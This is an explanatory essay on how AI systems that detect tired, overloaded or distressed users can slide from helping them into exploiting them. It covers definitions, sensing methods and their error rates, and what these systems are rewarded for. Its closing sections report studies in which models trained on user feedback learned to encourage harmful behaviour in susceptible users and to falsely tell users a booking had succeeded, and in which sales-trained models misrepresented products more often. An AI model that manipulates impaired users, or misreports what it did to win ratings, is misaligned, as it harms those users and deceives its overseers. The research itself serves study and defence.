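# When adapting to a user's impaired state becomes exploiting it

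## What counts as helping an impaired user and what counts as exploiting one

Some AI systems infer from a user's wording, behaviour, voice or body signals that the user is tired, overloaded or upset. They then adapt their output, for example by offering fewer choices, using shorter sentences or putting a different suggestion at the top. Such changes can help the user decide well, but they can also make the user easier to sell to, and both kinds of change may look the same on the screen.

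In a constructed example, a traveller misses the last connection of the night and opens the airline's chat assistant at 1 a.m. The traveller's messages are short and misspelt, and one repeats a question the assistant has already answered. The assistant infers that the traveller is exhausted and shows two options instead of the usual eight: a $180 upgrade and, below it, free rebooking.

The shorter list may help someone who can barely read the screen. The order needs a separate justification, since a tired person can read "free rebooking" as easily in first place as in second. But the airline makes both changes because it infers that the customer is tired, so it could truthfully describe both as a feature for tired customers.

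### The terms

A user is impaired when fatigue, overload or distress temporarily reduces their ability to weigh a decision. The operator is the business that deploys an AI model and writes its standing instructions, here the airline. Compliance means doing what the system suggests, such as buying, agreeing, staying in the conversation or disclosing something.

An accommodation changes the output to help an impaired user understand the choice and choose what they would choose unimpaired. Exploitation uses the impaired state to obtain a choice that serves another party and that the user would reject unimpaired. Both definitions depend on the unimpaired choice, which is what the same person would choose, with the same facts, when rested and calm. Nobody can observe that choice while the user is impaired, and the user's compliance is weak evidence of it. For example, a tired traveller with bad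 knees and a ten-hour flight ahead might still gladly pay $180 for a seat upgrade after a night's sleep.

Philosophers use "exploitation" more widely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) describes it as taking unfair advantage of someone, and includes bargains that leave both sides better off. In one of its cases, from John Locke, a merchant charges the captain of a ship in distress 5,000 pounds for an anchor that usually sells for about 100. The captain's judgement may be sound, and he would buy the anchor even if he were rested and calm, because he has no alternative. A stranded traveller often lacks both alternatives and sleep, and each is grounds for a different complaint. If the airline charged tired customers more than the going rate, Locke's objection would apply even to those who would have bought anyway. The narrower definition leaves unfair prices aside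 and covers only choices that go wrong because the person's judgement is reduced.

### Vulnerable groups and vulnerable moments

The usual way to protect people from exploitation is to list who needs protection, such as children, the very old, and people with certain diagnoses, and much of the law works this way. DiPaola and Calo, in *Socio-Digital Vulnerability*, object that the law treats vulnerability as a yes-or-no status, when everyone is vulnerable sometimes and to some degree. Their opening case is the companion chatbot Replika. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, worried about minors, ordered Replika's maker to stop collecting Italian users' data. The company then switched off erotic conversation altogether, apparently in response. The regulator meant to protect children, but the change hurt other users, some of whom had formed romantic attachments to their chatbots,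 and the reaction was bad enough that the company posted information on suicide prevention.

The stranded traveller may be a healthy forty-year-old lawyer who isn't on any list of vulnerable groups either. The bioethicist Florencia Luna proposes thinking of vulnerability as layers instead of labels. A person can acquire and lose layers one at a time, and several can overlap. In *Identifying and evaluating layers of vulnerability*, Luna (2019) adds that a layer is a disposition, like the fragility of glass, and needs a stimulus to become active. *Situational vulnerability within mental healthcare*, which applies the idea to psychiatric care, calls these stimuli triggers and notes that a layer's sources can be inside the person, such as age or illness, or outside, such as a policy. For the traveller, poor command of the airline's language might be a layer that causes no trouble until the missed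 flight and the late hour activate it. A night's sleep would remove the layer of fatigue but not the language problem.

A designer should therefore look for the trigger more than the type of person, and should consider the operator as a possible cause. DiPaola and Calo hold that it is wrong to take advantage of vulnerable people and also wrong to make people vulnerable for that purpose. An assistant that kept the traveller going in circles for twenty minutes before offering the upgrade would be causing some of the overload it then responded to.

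Some recent work on AI assesses vulnerability by a user's condition rather than by group membership. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, defines vulnerability as a state of compromised capacity for full autonomy. Its scale gives a score of zero to a user who has managed type 1 diabetes for about fifteen years and to another who still gets anxious on highways three years after a bad car accident. A list of vulnerable groups might well have included both. Users outside such groups can also become vulnerable, because fatigue, grief, illness, stress or financial pressure can temporarily reduce a user's ability to evaluate influence (*ComBodied Agents*, 2026).

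Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, work the idea out for chatbots that speak in a caring, human-like voice. Their unit is the "vulnerability situation", a combination of four things: the user's condition, the content of the conversation, the pattern that the exchange is building, and the technical and institutional setting, including any incentive to keep the user engaged. They describe five such situations, and a single conversation can involve several:

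- physical, where bodily safety is under threat;
- emotional, where the capacity to regulate feeling is under strain;
- cognitive, where the interaction may distort what the person believes;
- autonomy, where the person's decision-making is weak, under pressure or at risk of passing to the system;
- relational, where attachment leaves the person exposed to how the system responds.

The traveller is mostly in an autonomy situation. Xu and colleagues describe the danger there as "stealth influence", in which framing, order and warmth shape a decision while the user perceives no pressure. An upgrade offered with a sympathetic remark about the long night would fit that description closely.

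Xu and colleagues still let group membership raise the baseline of protection, though it doesn't decide the response. Their reason is that with minors, the most serious risk may never show in the conversation, so age is the only signal available. This approach seems right. They also concede that current systems can't reliably recognise situations, so their framework specifies what a system should respond to but leaves open whether any system can.

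### Three tests for the boundary

The literature on manipulation suggests checking three things: whether the influence bypasses the person's reasoning, whether the person ends up with something they would reject if they were unimpaired, and whose interest the change serves.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) draws an influential distinction between persuasion, coercion and manipulation. Persuasion offers reasons that a person can evaluate. Coercion removes options until only one is rational. Both are done openly. Manipulation is hidden influence that targets a weakness in how someone decides, without the person being aware of it or easily able to become aware. One example in the paper is a psychiatrist who advertises to people suspected of having depression, only at the hours when they are likely to feel worst. The airline case is similar, but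 uses inferred exhaustion instead of the time of day.

Susser and colleagues also discuss nudges, small changes to how a choice is laid out. They ask whether a nudge is hidden, and whether it exploits a weakness or tries to correct one. A nutrition label passes because it is open and helps people reflect. The airline's screen passes only in part. Cutting the list to two options corrects for overload, but putting the upgrade first relies on a tired reader taking whatever comes first. The traveller can see the price but can't know that a rested customer would have seen a different screen. Every word on the screen may also be true, but that doesn't rule out manipulation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, point out that someone who wants to keep you off a plane can tell you about real, recent crashes.

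Not everyone agrees that manipulation must be hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) observes that people commonly count nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure as manipulation, though these are rather hard to miss. The philosopher Radim Bělohrad defends a revised version that requires only the intention to stay hidden. Cohen (2023), in *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*, uses this version to argue that an app that helps people quit smoking is persuading them, even if it plays on emotion and peer pressure, because they know what it is designed to do and share the goal. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) similarly defines AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective hidden from the user. Focusing on hidden intentions is more useful for an assistant that works for a seller, because everybody knows that airlines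 sell upgrades, but few people would guess that the offer moved up the screen because they sounded tired.

Disclosure is less useful when the user is impaired. A "sponsored" label helps a rested reader judge what they are reading, but it helps much less if the reader is no longer taking in what is on the screen.

The outcome test is whether the person got something they would reject unimpaired. Carroll and colleagues discuss a definition of harm on which an action harms someone if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. Whether the two-item screen harmed the traveller under this definition depends on the baseline. Suppose the traveller, shown all eight options at 1 a.m., would have given up and slept on the terminal floor. The two-item screen is an improvement on that even if it costs $180, but it may be a loss of $180 compared with what the traveller would have picked when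 rested. The unimpaired choice is the stricter baseline, and the better one here, since an operator should get no credit for improving on a bad screen that it designed itself.

Carroll and colleagues mention asking people afterwards whether they approve of the change as one way to get at the answer. Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, give a reason for caution. They imagine an app that prompts its users to question social convention. One user, Cordula, drops several long-standing friends, takes up triathlon training and endorses all of it on reflection, yet to Klenk and Hancock she still seems manipulated. They admit that this verdict rests on an intuition about an invented case. The worry is also smaller for a single purchase, because one chat about a missed flight is unlikely to change the values by which the traveller judges the purchase the next morning. It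 is greater for systems that people use every day for months.

The third test is whether the behaviour earns money or, in a trained system, reward. Carroll and colleagues say that a system has an incentive for a behaviour when the behaviour raises its reward in training. More exactly, it has an incentive to control a variable X when a causal path runs from its actions through X to its reward. If the airline's assistant earns reward for upgrade sales, such a path runs from the screen layout, through the tired traveller's choice, to the reward, even if nobody at the airline intends it. A system with an incentive may still not act on it, because it may never have learned to.

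Far too much would count as exploitation under the interest test alone. Sellers normally gain when they sell, and a program that picks the next maths exercise has an incentive to change what its pupils believe, which is its purpose.

Exploitation as defined above combines the tests of outcome and interest, and treats bypassed reasoning as a warning sign. This is practical because an evaluator can ask buyers again the next day and can examine what the system is rewarded for. Awareness of influence is harder to measure because, as Carroll and colleagues note, merely asking whether a system influenced someone can prompt a yes. Under this definition, the assistant would not be exploiting tired travellers if it secretly steered them toward the free rebooking they would have wanted anyway, but Susser and colleagues would still call it manipulation. They hold that manipulation always does harm by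 damaging the process of deciding, though they allow that a large enough benefit can outweigh that harm.

### A case where the tests disagree

In another hypothetical case, a car's software infers that the driver is drowsy and suggests a break at a coffee chain that paid for the placement. The suggestion is suspect under the interest test. It passes the outcome test because the driver needs a break and would say so when rested. The result of the reasoning test depends on whether the driver knows about the payment, and a drowsy driver is too impaired to think much about what it means.

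The disagreement shrinks when whether to stop and where to stop are treated as separate choices. If the chain is at the next exit, the sponsor gains and the driver loses nothing. If the software skips a free rest area two kilometres away and recommends the sponsor's branch twenty kilometres away, "take a break" is still good advice, and a rested driver would agree with it. But a rested driver would reject the choice of location, which uses the driver's drowsiness to benefit the sponsor and adds eighteen kilometres of dangerous driving.

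The changes to the airline screen's length, order and available options should also be judged separately. If one of the six missing options was a refund or a hotel room, leaving it out may matter more than putting the upgrade first.

### Why leaving the screen alone is no way out

An operator who never adapts to impaired users can also harm them. The eight-option list is itself a design choice, made for a reader with attention to spare. An exhausted traveller may tap the first item, miss the free one in sixth place, or close the chat. Xu and colleagues make a related argument that stripping warmth from every chatbot reply leaves a system "differently unsafe". They are writing about emotional support, where some isolated users do benefit from warmth, so their argument applies to menus only by analogy. In both cases, though, withholding help harms some of the people who need it.

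Something has to come first on the airline's screen, but that doesn't entitle the airline to put whatever tired people are most likely to buy there. Defenders of nudges argue that choosing an order deliberately cannot be manipulative, since some order is inevitable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation gives a counterexample. Jones is on a crowded subway car on his way to a job interview, and he is bound to bump into other passengers, but he still isn't entitled to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes.

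*ComBodied Agents* also warns that protection should not become paternalism. An assistant that decides on its own what a tired adult gets to see takes away some of that person's choice, even if it selects well. A defensible version of the 1 a.m. screen would probably show free rebooking first and the upgrade second with its price, keep all eight options one tap away, and offer to hold a seat until morning if the airline can do that. Holding the seat is especially attractive because it lets the traveller decide after sleeping.

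## How systems infer that a user is tired, overloaded or distressed

The airline's assistant cannot measure exhaustion, so it has to guess from short, misspelt messages and a repeated question at 1 a.m. Other systems start from the voice, the face or the skin, but they go from signal to changed output in similar steps.

### From raw signal to instruction

Phone typing illustrates the steps clearly. The raw signal is a stream of timestamped taps. Software condenses the taps into features, such as characters per second or the share of taps that are deletions, then compares each feature with the same person's usual value, because people differ. Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Patterns of smartphone typing performance by time awake*, followed 366 first-year doctors in the United States for two months and found average speeds from 2.1 to 6.6 characters per second. A speed of 3.5 would be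 very slow for some of these doctors and fast for others, so Fang and colleagues scored each session against the doctor's own average. *ExPerT* (2026), which uses typing rhythm to estimate how much a user knows about a subject, gives the same reason for avoiding pooled data: a model trained on many people's typing tends to average away the differences that matter.

The system then turns the features into an estimate, usually a score that counts as "impaired" above some threshold, and passes it to whatever produces the output. With a language model, one line added to the instructions is enough, such as "the user seems tired; offer two options", and the user may never see it. Similarly, a draft protocol from Euro NCAP (2024), the European car-safety rating body, describes a "high sensitivity mode" in which a car warns or intervenes earlier once it has classed its driver as impaired.

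Comparison with a personal baseline is the step most likely to be missing in practice. If the stranded traveller has never used the airline's chat, the assistant can only compare them with other customers, so someone who always types short, misspelt messages will look exhausted even when they are rested.

### What users say and do

The simplest way for a system to learn that a user is tired, overloaded or distressed is for the user to say so. Users may type that they are exhausted, or press a button designed to signal it. In *RecalibrateGPT*, Wani (2026) built five one-click controls for chatbot conversations, aimed at kinds of fatigue such as decision paralysis and the effort of retyping requests. In a pilot with twelve experienced users, the controls halved reported mental workload. The pilot was very small, but an advantage of the approach is that users decide for themselves when they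 need relief.

People who need help often don't ask for it. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (Liu, Karoui and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which often fewer than 10% of survey respondents used optional explanations. This is a strong argument for sensing a user's state without waiting to be told.

Behaviour is the easiest thing to sense, since websites and phones already record much of it. Fang and colleagues found that doctors typed fastest about 7.5 hours after waking, at roughly 0.1 standard deviations above their own average, and had slowed to about 0.1 below it by 15.3 hours. The timing fits laboratory tests of alertness, in which lapses increase after about 15.8 hours awake. Doctors also typed more slowly at night regardless of how long they had been up, so the hour of day provides some information beyond time awake.

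But the effect is tiny. If typing speeds follow a bell curve, the share of sessions at least 0.1 standard deviations below average would rise only from about 42% at the best hour to about 50% after 15 hours awake. Fang and colleagues did find that more than 40% of sessions were that slow even at the daily peak. One slow session is therefore very weak evidence of fatigue, though weeks of data may reveal a pattern. Deletions, a rough proxy for typing errors, barely changed. The study used hours awake as a stand-in for fatigue and had no data on caffeine or on what the doctors were writing.

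Driving is an easier case, because steering is a more uniform task than chatting. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) requires drowsiness warning systems in cars to recognise driving or steering patterns typical of a tired driver, and to give a warning at level 8 or above on the nine-point Karolinska Sleepiness Scale. These systems can therefore be tested against an agreed standard, whereas none exists for detecting tiredness in airline customers.

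A system can also estimate load from a person's circumstances. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes doing this for submarine crews, using the boat's depth, the number of vessels it is tracking and how often it has manoeuvred in the past hour. The paper presents the link to human performance as a hypothesis that still needs testing. Similarly, an airline's records show which travellers have missed the last connection of the night, which may well be a better clue to their state than anything in their typing.

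### Voice and face

Voice assistants can now respond to how people sound as well as what they say. Google Cloud's *Configure Gemini capabilities* describes a setting called Affective Dialog, which is meant to make the model respond to the user's tone of voice and emotional expression. A developer can turn it on with one line of code, without building a separate detector, but that may leave no separate estimate of the user's emotional state to check.

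Emotion recognisers do much worse on ordinary speech than their headline scores suggest. *Benchmarking Open-Source Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Mandarin Spine Clinic Consultations* (Yeung, He and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on 65 clips of patients and relatives talking to doctors. The two best were right 61.5% of the time, but human raters had labelled 58.5% of the clips neutral, so a program that always answered "neutral" would have done nearly as well. The two best correctly identified 37 of the 38 neutral clips but only three of the other 27, with almost no success on sadness, fear or anger.

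The same predictions score 87.2% on another measure, which averages accuracy over the six emotions. On that measure, for example, a recogniser that never detects fear still scores for every clip it correctly classes as "not fear". Buyers should therefore ask what proportion of frightened people a system detects.

The human labels were also unreliable. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the raters had a median of 0.23 and averaged only 0.08 for fear. The six labels didn't include "tired" or "in pain", though both are probably common in a spine clinic. This was a small pilot with open-source software, and large commercial voice models may do better. But *Lessons Learnt* (2025) reports a similar pattern on a larger challenge using natural speech. Its best system reached 60.5% accuracy over eight emotions, but only 0.355 out of 1 on macro-F1, a score that penalises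 both misses and false alarms and gives rare emotions the same weight as common ones.

Recognisers that combine voice, face and words also struggle with unfamiliar material. In *SpEmoC* (2026), a benchmark for such recognisers, one trained and tested on the same collection scored 52.7 out of 100 on macro-F1. The score fell to 26.6 and 17.1 on two other collections. Checking whether a driver's eyes are closed is a much narrower task than naming an emotion, so a camera's success at it is little evidence that a system can recognise emotions.

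### Body sensors

A watch can measure heart rate well and still be wrong about stress, because the body reacts in similar ways to quite different experiences. In Leiden University's *Does your smartwatch say you're stressed?* (2025), the psychologist Eiko Fried explains that a faster heartbeat may mean that someone is afraid, excited, stressed or sexually aroused. Skin conductance also rises when the nervous system is activated, whatever the reason. To infer an emotion from this activation, a system needs information about what is happening to the person, which the wrist sensor doesn't provide.

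Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues' *Associations between ecological momentary assessment and passive sensor data* (2025) measured how closely smartwatch data matched students' own reports. The students wore a Garmin watch for three months and, four times a day, answered short questions about how they felt. When a student's stress rating rose by one point on a seven-point scale, the watch's stress score rose on average by 0.49 points out of 100. Going from "not at all" to "very much" stressed would therefore raise the watch's score by about three points, while the statistical model's typical error was about 22 points. The University of Marburg's *New publication* (2025) gives the final sample as 781 students and reports that the watch data and self-reports agreed well on sleep and less on tiredness, while for most people the two measures of stress did not overlap.

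The self-report isn't a perfect standard either. *Measuring Perceived Stress in Healthy Adults in Daily Life*, a review, treats bodily and felt stress as related but distinct processes that run on different timescales, so one would expect a modest correlation between them. Someone may also be too worn down to notice how impaired they are. But the watch's stress score may not make the best use of the watch's own data. In *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements* (2025), heart rate alone was more strongly associated with self-reported stress than Garmin's stress score was.

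Some systems have reached higher accuracy, but usually on other tasks or with better equipment. *Digital phenotyping for assessment and prediction of interoception, chronic stress, and self-regulation*, another review, lists wrist-worn systems that classified chronic stress with 69% and 79% accuracy. Chronic stress builds up over time, so we can't infer from these figures whether a system can recognise that someone is unfit to make a decision tonight. Conklin and colleagues note that laboratory systems estimate mental load with over 90% accuracy, but these systems depend on body-worn and eye-tracking sensors.

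Consumer devices are nevertheless collecting more of this data. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the public consultation on the Digital Fairness Act* describes a growing number of wellness products, such as meditation aids and focus trackers, that collect or infer emotional and cognitive states. The centre, a European think tank, warns that a company could adjust its tone, timing or discounts when a user seems stressed or tired, and that a chatbot could receive the same information. It gives no evidence that companies already do this. The technical step is not large, though, because Wei and colleagues have already used a headset in an experiment on AI persuasion. The law limits some uses of emotion recognition, but a device can collect data for one purpose long before anyone thinks of another use for it.

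### A system that decides when to offer help

Liu and colleagues built a complete system and tested it with 32 people, who answered general-knowledge questions on a computer. Two electrodes on the fingers measured skin conductance, and the browser recorded how often the mouse changed vertical direction, how often it stopped and for how long. One model estimated overload from skin conductance and another from mouse movements, both taking the difficulty of the question into account. If the higher of the two estimates exceeded a threshold, the system displayed a box offering help. Participants who accepted could select part of the question for a language model to explain.

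Each person first answered 20 questions that calibrated the system to their ratings of mental effort. The threshold then moved with every answer. It dropped sharply if the system had offered no help and the person got the question wrong, and it rose sharply if the person declined help and got the question right. Everyone also did one block with these adjustments reversed and one with random adjustments. The explanations came from the same model throughout, so only the timing differed.

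After each question, participants reported whether they had needed help. The detector matched their answer 61% of the time with the proper adjustments, 48% with random ones and 43% with reversed ones. Participants answered 41% of questions correctly in the calibration block and 62% with the proper adjustments. Their scores also rose in the two control blocks, to 55% and 51%, so good timing accounts for 7 to 11 points of the 21-point gain, which is still useful given how often the detector was wrong.

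It's less clear how much of the gain came from the sensors. The system knew the right answers and used them to adjust its threshold, and the study had no condition without the skin and mouse data. With the proper adjustments, the system also offered help on 14 of the 20 questions on average, which made it less likely to miss someone who needed it. A shop assistant has no answer key for what a customer ought to choose, so it could not use this method directly.

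The finding about individual differences is easier to generalize. Liu and colleagues warn that 15 seconds of mouse hesitation may be a sign of struggle in one user and the normal pace of another. A fixed rule of offering help after 15 seconds would keep interrupting careful readers and miss quick users who have begun to slow down. Even with personal calibration, the system was at first too sensitive for six participants and offered them help too often.

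### How often an alarm is right

A detector can be much better than these and still raise mostly false alarms, because most users are not impaired most of the time. Suppose that 10% of sessions involve an impaired user. Suppose also that the detector has 80% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 80% of impaired users, and 90% specificity, meaning that it correctly leaves 90% of the others alone. In 1,000 sessions:

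| | Impaired | Not impaired | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| No alarm | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

If 10% of users are impaired, the detector produces 80 true alarms and 90 false ones per 1,000 sessions, so only 47% of its alarms are right. That share depends heavily on how common impairment is. If 40% of the people chatting with an airline at 1 a.m. are impaired, the same detector produces 320 true alarms and 60 false ones per 1,000 sessions, and 84% of its alarms are right. A company that tests its detector on stranded night passengers and then runs it all day will greatly overestimate how often its alarms are right.

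The consequences of an error depend on what the alarm triggers. In the survey experiment, a false alarm meant the user had to dismiss an offer with one click, and 30 of the 32 participants didn't find the system disruptive. A miss could do more harm. Liu and colleagues argue that struggling once without help can make a user's later answers worse, and some participants became frustrated waiting for help that never appeared. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the side of offering help.

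That advice suits visible offers that people can refuse much better than it suits silent changes. If the airline's assistant wrongly classes a rested traveller as exhausted, the traveller loses six of eight options without knowing it. An exhausted traveller it fails to detect has to struggle through the full list. But if the system uses the estimate to exploit people, tired customers are harmed when it detects them correctly, so better detection helps users only if the system then responds in a way that is good for them.

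### Why a seller doesn't need the right answer

Poor accuracy gives users little protection, because a wrong estimate changes the screen just as a right one does. A model that receives the line "the user seems tired" has no evidence against it, so the rested traveller still sees the upgrade first.

A seller may only need to predict a purchase, not estimate tiredness. Siepe and colleagues point out that sensor data could still have predictive value despite matching poorly with what people report. Suppose the airline took the moving threshold from the survey experiment and replaced "answered correctly" with "bought the upgrade". Each sale would make the system quicker to show the offer in similar moments, and each refusal would make it slower. Over thousands of chats, it could learn that short messages after midnight are associated with sales, without anyone finding out whether those customers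 were tired, in a hurry or wealthy.

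## How outputs change for an impaired user, and what the system is rewarded for

Once the airline's assistant has classed a traveller as tired, it can change its output in a few ways. For each change, the invented examples below give a helpful use, an exploitative use, and a way an outsider could tell the two apart, usually by comparing what tired and rested customers see.

| Change | Helpful use | Exploitative use | Observable difference |
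|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer options | Hides flights that the traveller can no longer catch | Hides the refund and the free hotel room | Which options disappear, and how many taps it takes to get them back |
| Shorter text | Cuts repetition | Cuts the cancellation terms | Whether the price, the terms and the free alternative are still there |
| Preset default | Preselects free rebooking | Preselects the upgrade | What someone pays by tapping "continue" without reading |
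| Warmer tone | Sympathises, then gives the same facts | Sympathises only while presenting the upgrade | Whether the tone stays warm after the customer says no |
| Fewer confirmations | Drops them for steps that cost nothing | Drops the last one before payment | Whether the unconfirmed step costs money or is hard to undo |
| Different timing | Sends the hotel voucher before the desk closes | Sends the offer at the hour when tired people buy most | Whether messages follow the customer's deadlines or past sales |
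| Postponement | Holds the seat and its price until morning | Delays the refund request but not the purchase | Whether buying and cancelling are equally slow |
| Handover to a human | Transfers the chat to someone who can rebook and refund | Transfers it to a salesperson, with a note that the customer is exhausted | What the employee may do, what earns them a bonus, and what the note contains |

Most of these checks compare how a change treats paid and free options. An assistant that halves every description is probably saving the reader effort, but one that shortens only the refund terms is not. An auditor can check this without knowing what the designers intended, but needs records of what different customers saw, which no single customer has. The checks can also mislead, because a change that looks generous can leave users worse off. For example, if an assistant preselects free rebooking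 but the free flight leaves fourteen hours later, some exhausted travellers would have been better off paying.

### Confirmations and restrictions

A system has good reasons to ask less of a tired person. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) reviews research on people who work with AI systems. It reports that too many plausible options can leave these people unable to decide, and that long explanations can tire them into accepting whatever the system suggests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve one step after another stop paying attention to what they approve. It recommends adding friction at carefully chosen points. For the airline, that might mean looking up flights without confirmation and asking once, clearly, before spending $180.

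*Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports how such design choices affect people with cognitive impairment. The study covered 45 people, most of whom had a lasting mild or moderate condition. The researchers interviewed 31 directly and relied on doctors or relatives for the other 14. Participants used medical question-and-answer assistants, memory-training tools, health apps and companion chatbots. Many of these systems split tasks into steps, asked for a relative's approval or avoided definite answers.

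Some participants found the protection exhausting. One man said an app kept asking him questions when he was already tired, until he no longer wanted to use it. He also couldn't change the time of a reminder without a second person's face scan. A 66-year-old woman called the accessibility features "big barriers" and complained that tasks she could have done alone now took many steps and involved other people.

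Restrictions could also keep users from getting useful answers. A 65-year-old man sometimes wanted only a general idea about a health question, but the system always told him to ask a doctor. Participants didn't object to every restriction, though. A 67-year-old man trusted an assistant that declined to say what was causing his dizziness, but resented being told to ask his family about things he could decide himself.

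People with severe impairment seldom complained. Meng and colleagues warn against treating this as satisfaction, because relatives often made the choices for them and some may no longer have been able to say what bothered them. Airlines should be similarly careful with their chat records, since a traveller too tired to argue may look satisfied.

Meng and colleagues suggest that systems should switch from step-by-step questions to more direct guidance when users show signs of fatigue. This seems sensible, but it also gives a system more influence when the user is least able to check its guidance. That's a bigger problem with an airline system that sells upgrades than with a memory-training tool. The study doesn't show how well the switch would work, because it relied on people's recollections of existing systems and didn't test an adaptive one.

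### Choosing the moment

Health researchers use just-in-time adaptive interventions, usually delivered by phone, to provide the right type and amount of support at the right time as a person's state and circumstances change. In *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs) in Mobile Health*, Nahum-Shani and colleagues set out design principles for these programmes. One of them, HeartSteps, uses the time of day, the weather and the user's location to decide when to suggest physical activity.

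*Applying the Just-In-Time Adaptive Intervention Framework to the Development of Gambling Interventions* recommends that such a programme act when a person is at risk of harm or has an opportunity to make a healthy change. The person should also be receptive, meaning able or willing to take in the support and use it. The stranded traveller needs a bed and a flight, but at 1 a.m. is probably not receptive to a comparison of eight fares.

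*Graphing the Everyday* (2026) notes that models can predict receptivity only to a degree, and that asking people at the moment of need takes effort when they have little to spare. It proposes that users describe their routines and say when they expect to be reachable. The evidence that personalized behaviour-change programmes work is at an early stage. In *Personalized interventions for behaviour change*, a review of 62 such programmes, 71% of the studies aimed to test whether the programme was feasible, acceptable or usable. Just over half of the programmes adapted only to what users reported about themselves, so the review offers limited support for adapting to sensed states.

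A company can use the same estimate to time a sale. Suppose an app can detect when a gambler is tempted to bet and is also looking at their phone. A support service could send encouragement to stop at that moment, while a casino could send a bonus. A companion app whose maker earns more when users stay longer could use a similar estimate to decide when to send a message.

But someone can be receptive to a sale without being receptive to help. An exhausted traveller may be unable to compare fares but still able to tap "buy". How the system responds depends on what its operator counts as success. A system designed to help would offer a bed now and leave the fares until morning, while one designed to sell would show the upgrade immediately.

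### How sales data can produce exploitation without intent

Suppose the airline tests the long list of eight options against the short list of two, with the upgrade on top, and knows which customers are tired. These constructed figures give the share of customers who buy the upgrade:

| | Long list | Short list |
|---|---|---|
| Rested customers | 20% | 18% |
| Tired customers | 22% | 34% |

A simple learning program could show the two lists at random for a while, count the sales in each group, and then give each group the list that sold more. Rested customers would get the long list (20% against 18%). Tired customers would get the short one (34% against 22%), even if nobody at the airline had thought of targeting them.

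A designer who only wanted to help might make the same choice to spare tired customers the long list. The learning program and the designer would then produce the same screens and sales records.

For every 1,000 tired customers, the short list leads to 120 more upgrade sales, worth $21,600. Some of those 120 people, or all of them, may have wanted the better seat all along and would have given up on the long list. Some or all may instead have preferred free rebooking and tapped the first thing they saw. To tell which, we would need to find out what the buyers want once they are rested and informed.

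Comparing tired customers with rested ones also doesn't show whether the short list helps tired customers or exploits them. The comparison suggests that the list affects them differently from rested customers, but we would expect that in either case.

The learning program and the helpful designer pick the same screen only because they have so few options. Suppose the airline adds a third screen, with free rebooking first and the upgrade second, and tired customers buy fewer upgrades from it. A program rewarded for sales will drop the new screen even if more customers would be glad of it the next morning, while the helpful designer would keep it. An airline that looked only at sales would consider the designer's choice a mistake.

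A sales reward can also affect what an assistant says about a product. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models to write sales pitches for electronics. Simulated customers compared two pitches for each product, and El and Zou trained the models on the pitch most customers preferred. In one version, the models also learned to predict the customers' comments. The models had instructions to stay truthful.

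With that version of the training, a Llama model won about 56% of sales contests against its untrained self, and real people also preferred its pitches in 56% of 925 comparisons. The share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, a small absolute increase that El and Zou report as a 14% rise. The other model, Qwen, gained almost no sales, but its misrepresentation rate rose from 0.91% to 1.27%. The experiment didn't vary whether customers were tired, so it shows that a sales reward can encourage misleading claims but not that a model will direct them at impaired people.

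### Learning to target susceptible users

User ratings are easy to collect but can be misleading, so rewarding customer satisfaction instead of sales may be less safe than it seems. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on real conversations that users rated favourably even though their beliefs, values or actions became less well aligned with reality. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) notes that developers repeatedly retrain many models on new batches of user feedback, and points to a 2025 disclosure by OpenAI about sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

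In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how training on ratings can change a model's behavior. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave it the equivalent of a thumbs up or thumbs down. In each round, the researchers trained the model toward the best-rated conversations and away from the worst-rated ones, then collected new conversations with the updated model. They repeated this until the ratings stopped improving.

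In one test, the model acted as a therapy chatbot for simulated users tempted by drugs, violence or theft. Most users gave good ratings for sound advice, but a minority, whom Williams and colleagues call "gameable", gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged the harmful behaviour. The model received notes implying that the gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the other users were independent.

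Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The reward favoured this because the model could get the highest ratings from both groups only by treating them differently. Williams and colleagues found that the result held even when the notes didn't describe the gameable users as gullible.

Another test was closer to the airline case. The assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted the error. After training, it often told them that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. All users in this test were gameable in the sense that they rated what they could see, so being rested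 would have done little to protect them from a hidden error.

Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. The first was to mix standard safety examples into the training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy test, even when they made up 75% of the data, but it improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks. An operator relying on those scores could easily conclude that the problem had been solved.

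The second remedy was to have another model remove harmful conversations before training. Williams and colleagues tried several versions of this filter, including a five-point harm scale and one that used rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the booking test, it stopped the assistant from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the assistant learned to discourage users from booking instead. In the therapy test, the filter removed many harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones that got through.

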